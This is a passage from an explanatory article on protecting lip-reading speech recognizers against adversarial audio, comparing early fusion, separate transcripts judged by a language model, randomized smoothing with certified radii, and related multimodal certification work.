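|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and lips | 21.6% | 17.9% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| Sound and fused | 17.1% | 26.7% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 14.8% |

With competing speech, the fused transcript was much less useful than the one from the lips alone, even though it drew on the same video. Kim, Jang and colleagues conclude that early fusion had made the visual information depend on the corrupted sound. In the babble column, the fused transcript was more useful, but Auto-AVSR's training had included babble. These results suggest that a fused recognizer handles the kinds of bad sound it was trained on but lets other kinds, which would normally include adversarial audio, corrupt its transcript.

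Even on clean recordings, DualHyp had a lower WER (1.9%) than Whisper alone (3.8%) or Whisper corrected by a language model without lip reading (2.6%). With clean video and noisy sound, its WER was 11.5%, compared with 26.9% for the lip reader alone.

All of these tests used ordinary corruption, and an attack would make the language model's choice harder. The lip-reading transcripts would be unaffected, but they are rough, whereas a successful attack could make Whisper produce five fluent transcripts that agree with one another. Kim, Jang and colleagues show a case where noise had this effect. Whisper's guesses read well but were entirely wrong, and the language model followed them.

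They fixed that case by adding RelPrompt, which labels each 0.4 seconds of sound and video as clean, noisy or mixed. When the sound was labelled noisy, the language model switched to the lip reader. But the labels describe the noise rather than the errors. At 10 dB, the predictor flagged 78% of the noisy segments even though the WER was only 2.5%, and it flagged fewer as the noise became quieter. If it labelled a perturbation at 35 dB as clean, the label would indicate to the language model that the false transcript was reliable.

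Under a more cautious rule, the system would ask for a repeat, or hold back a command, whenever the two sets of transcripts differ too much. Separate transcripts make this possible because a person or a simple program can compare them, unlike fused features. The comparison still wouldn't reveal an attack that swaps one homophene for another.

DualHyp adds delay because its language model can't start until both recognizers finish, though the recognizers can run at the same time. It also depends on a good lip reader. In French, the available lip reader had a WER of 81.7%, and the system that used its transcripts had a WER of 47.9%, slightly worse than Whisper's 46.8%.

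### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing is the clearest way to turn lip video's benefit in noise into protection against attacks. The system adds random noise to the recording, transcribes it, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and takes a vote among the transcripts. An attacker can't predict this noise when choosing the perturbation.

Suppose the recognizer makes a single decision, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ per sample, and the right answer comes out in a share p of the noisy runs. Adding a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy recordings by the length of δ. If δ is short compared with the cloud, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes can't change. In the worst case, p falls to

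Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. No perturbation shorter than R, the certified radius, can change the result of the vote. With more than two possible answers, the general formula is R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)], where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the most common answer and the runner-up.

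This is the earlier formula for the distance to the nearest error, with p in place of 1 − μ. The earlier result was an estimate because it assumed a flat boundary between right and wrong transcripts. The formula now holds for a boundary of any shape, because the system takes a vote over noisy copies instead of relying on the recognizer's single answer.

The proof also makes no assumption about the recognizer, so the recognizer may read lips. If the attacker can't alter the video, the video is a fixed part of the function that turns sound into words, and the theorem applies unchanged, with noise added only to the sound. The guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, including those chosen by an attacker who has seen the video.

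Lip video's full gain in white noise then carries over to the certified radius R, because R is proportional to the noise level σ for a fixed p. If lip video lets a recognizer keep the same p in noise that is 4 dB louder, R also grows by 4 dB.

Smoothing might also make the second premise hold. Recognizers tend to rely more on the lips in loud noise, but probably would not do so for a quiet perturbation. A smoothed system adds noise to all its input, so the recognizer would rely more on the lips whether or not there was an attack. As the added noise gets louder, an audio-only recognizer eventually falls below p = ½ and loses its guarantee. An audio-visual recognizer can keep p above ½ for any word that can be identified from the lips alone, so R grows without limit as the noise increases, although by then the system is only reading lips.

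### How far the guarantee reaches

The radius R is small at noise levels where recognizers still work well. With smoothing noise at 0 dB, as in the earlier example, the guarantee for one second of speech covers attacks no louder than 43.5 dB SNR for p = 80% and 37.7 dB for p = 95%. Even p = 99.9% would extend it only to 32.2 dB. A longer recording has a larger ‖x‖ but the same R, so for four seconds of speech an attack must be 6 dB quieter to fall within the guarantee. Attacks at 35 dB severely degrade undefended recognizers, and many of them would fall outside the guarantee.

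Voting on whole transcripts is also useless, because Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy runs typically gave 100 different transcripts. They instead asked whether the output stays within a chosen WER, k, of some reference sentence. If it does so in a share p of the noisy runs, it will still do so in more than half of them after any perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). The reference is normally the system's own transcript, so the guarantee limits how far an attacker can move the output but doesn't ensure that the original output was correct.

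Estimating p takes many runs. If every run passes the test, 16 runs show with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 65%, which gives a radius of 0.38σ. A hundred runs give 1.5σ, and 10,000 give 3.2σ. Olivier and Raj did not have the compute to run a large recognizer tens of thousands of times per sentence, so they proved that certification was possible but did not certify any transcripts.

They did test smoothing as a practical defence on the audio-only recognizer DeepSpeech2, using 16 runs and a word-by-word vote. The attacker had white-box access, knew about the defence, and averaged gradients over 16 noisy copies. The table gives WERs, capped at 100%, on 100 audiobook recordings. The last column gives the SNR of the perturbation a targeted attack needed.

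| Version | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| Trained on white noise | 13% | 46% | 63% | 83% | 100% | 15 dB |
| Trained on white noise, smoothed, with a vote | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |

With smoothing and noise training together, an untargeted attack needed a perturbation about 10 dB stronger to do the same damage, and a targeted attack needed roughly nine times the amplitude. This is a larger gain than lip video has shown in most kinds of noise. It still falls far short of restoring accuracy, since a perturbation at 35 dB left a third of the words wrong, and the WER without an attack nearly doubled.

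Lip video could reduce the loss of clean accuracy that smoothing causes. Much of that loss comes from the added noise, and recovering words from noise is what audio-visual recognizers do best. Nobody appears to have published a smoothed speech recognizer that uses lip video. Building one would require no new theory, but the recognizer would have to be trained on white noise, which the usual audio-visual training recipes leave out.

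Research on certifying systems with several inputs has gone in other directions. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) recognized emotions from faces and voices by voting over random subsets of the input, each containing 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio values. It could guarantee more than 40% of the answers when an attacker changed any 8 elements of each stream, but none when the attacker changed 10. By its formula, even a network that never erred could tolerate changes to at most 54 audio values, and only if the video was untouched. An attack that slightly alters every audio sample is well outside this kind of guarantee.

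Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derived a single certified radius for attacks on an image and a text together, and applied it to safety filters. Such joint certificates would matter against an attacker who can alter the lip video as well as the audio. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes end-to-end certification of fusion and word-by-word decoding as still challenging.

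### What each method costs

| Method | Attacks in the tests | Clean accuracy | Computation | Need for good video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | White-box, on all inputs | Between a gain of 1 point and a loss of 7 | Much longer training, normal speed in use | Probably higher if training attacks only the sound |
| Odd-one-out fusion | White-box, on one of three inputs | Almost unchanged, or a few points lower | Retrains only the fusion; small extra networks in use | High whenever it discards the sound |
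| Separate transcripts | None, only ordinary corruption | Better than sound alone | Two recognizers, then a language model | High; a poor lip reader can do harm |
| Randomized smoothing | White-box, on sound without video | WER up from 8% to 14% | 16 runs per recording; thousands for a guarantee | None so far; with lip video, rises with the added noise |

Live captioning leaves no time for a language model to compare ten transcripts, but an adversarially trained recognizer runs at its usual speed. For a recorded hearing or a spoken bank transfer, a few seconds' delay is acceptable, and a warning that sound and lips disagree may be more useful than a slightly better transcript.

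A system could also combine these methods by smoothing the audio recognizer and keeping the lip reader separate. An attacker would then need a louder perturbation to corrupt the audio transcript, and the lip reader's transcript would remain intact. On a video call where the lip reader gets almost nothing right, only smoothing and adversarial training would offer any protection.
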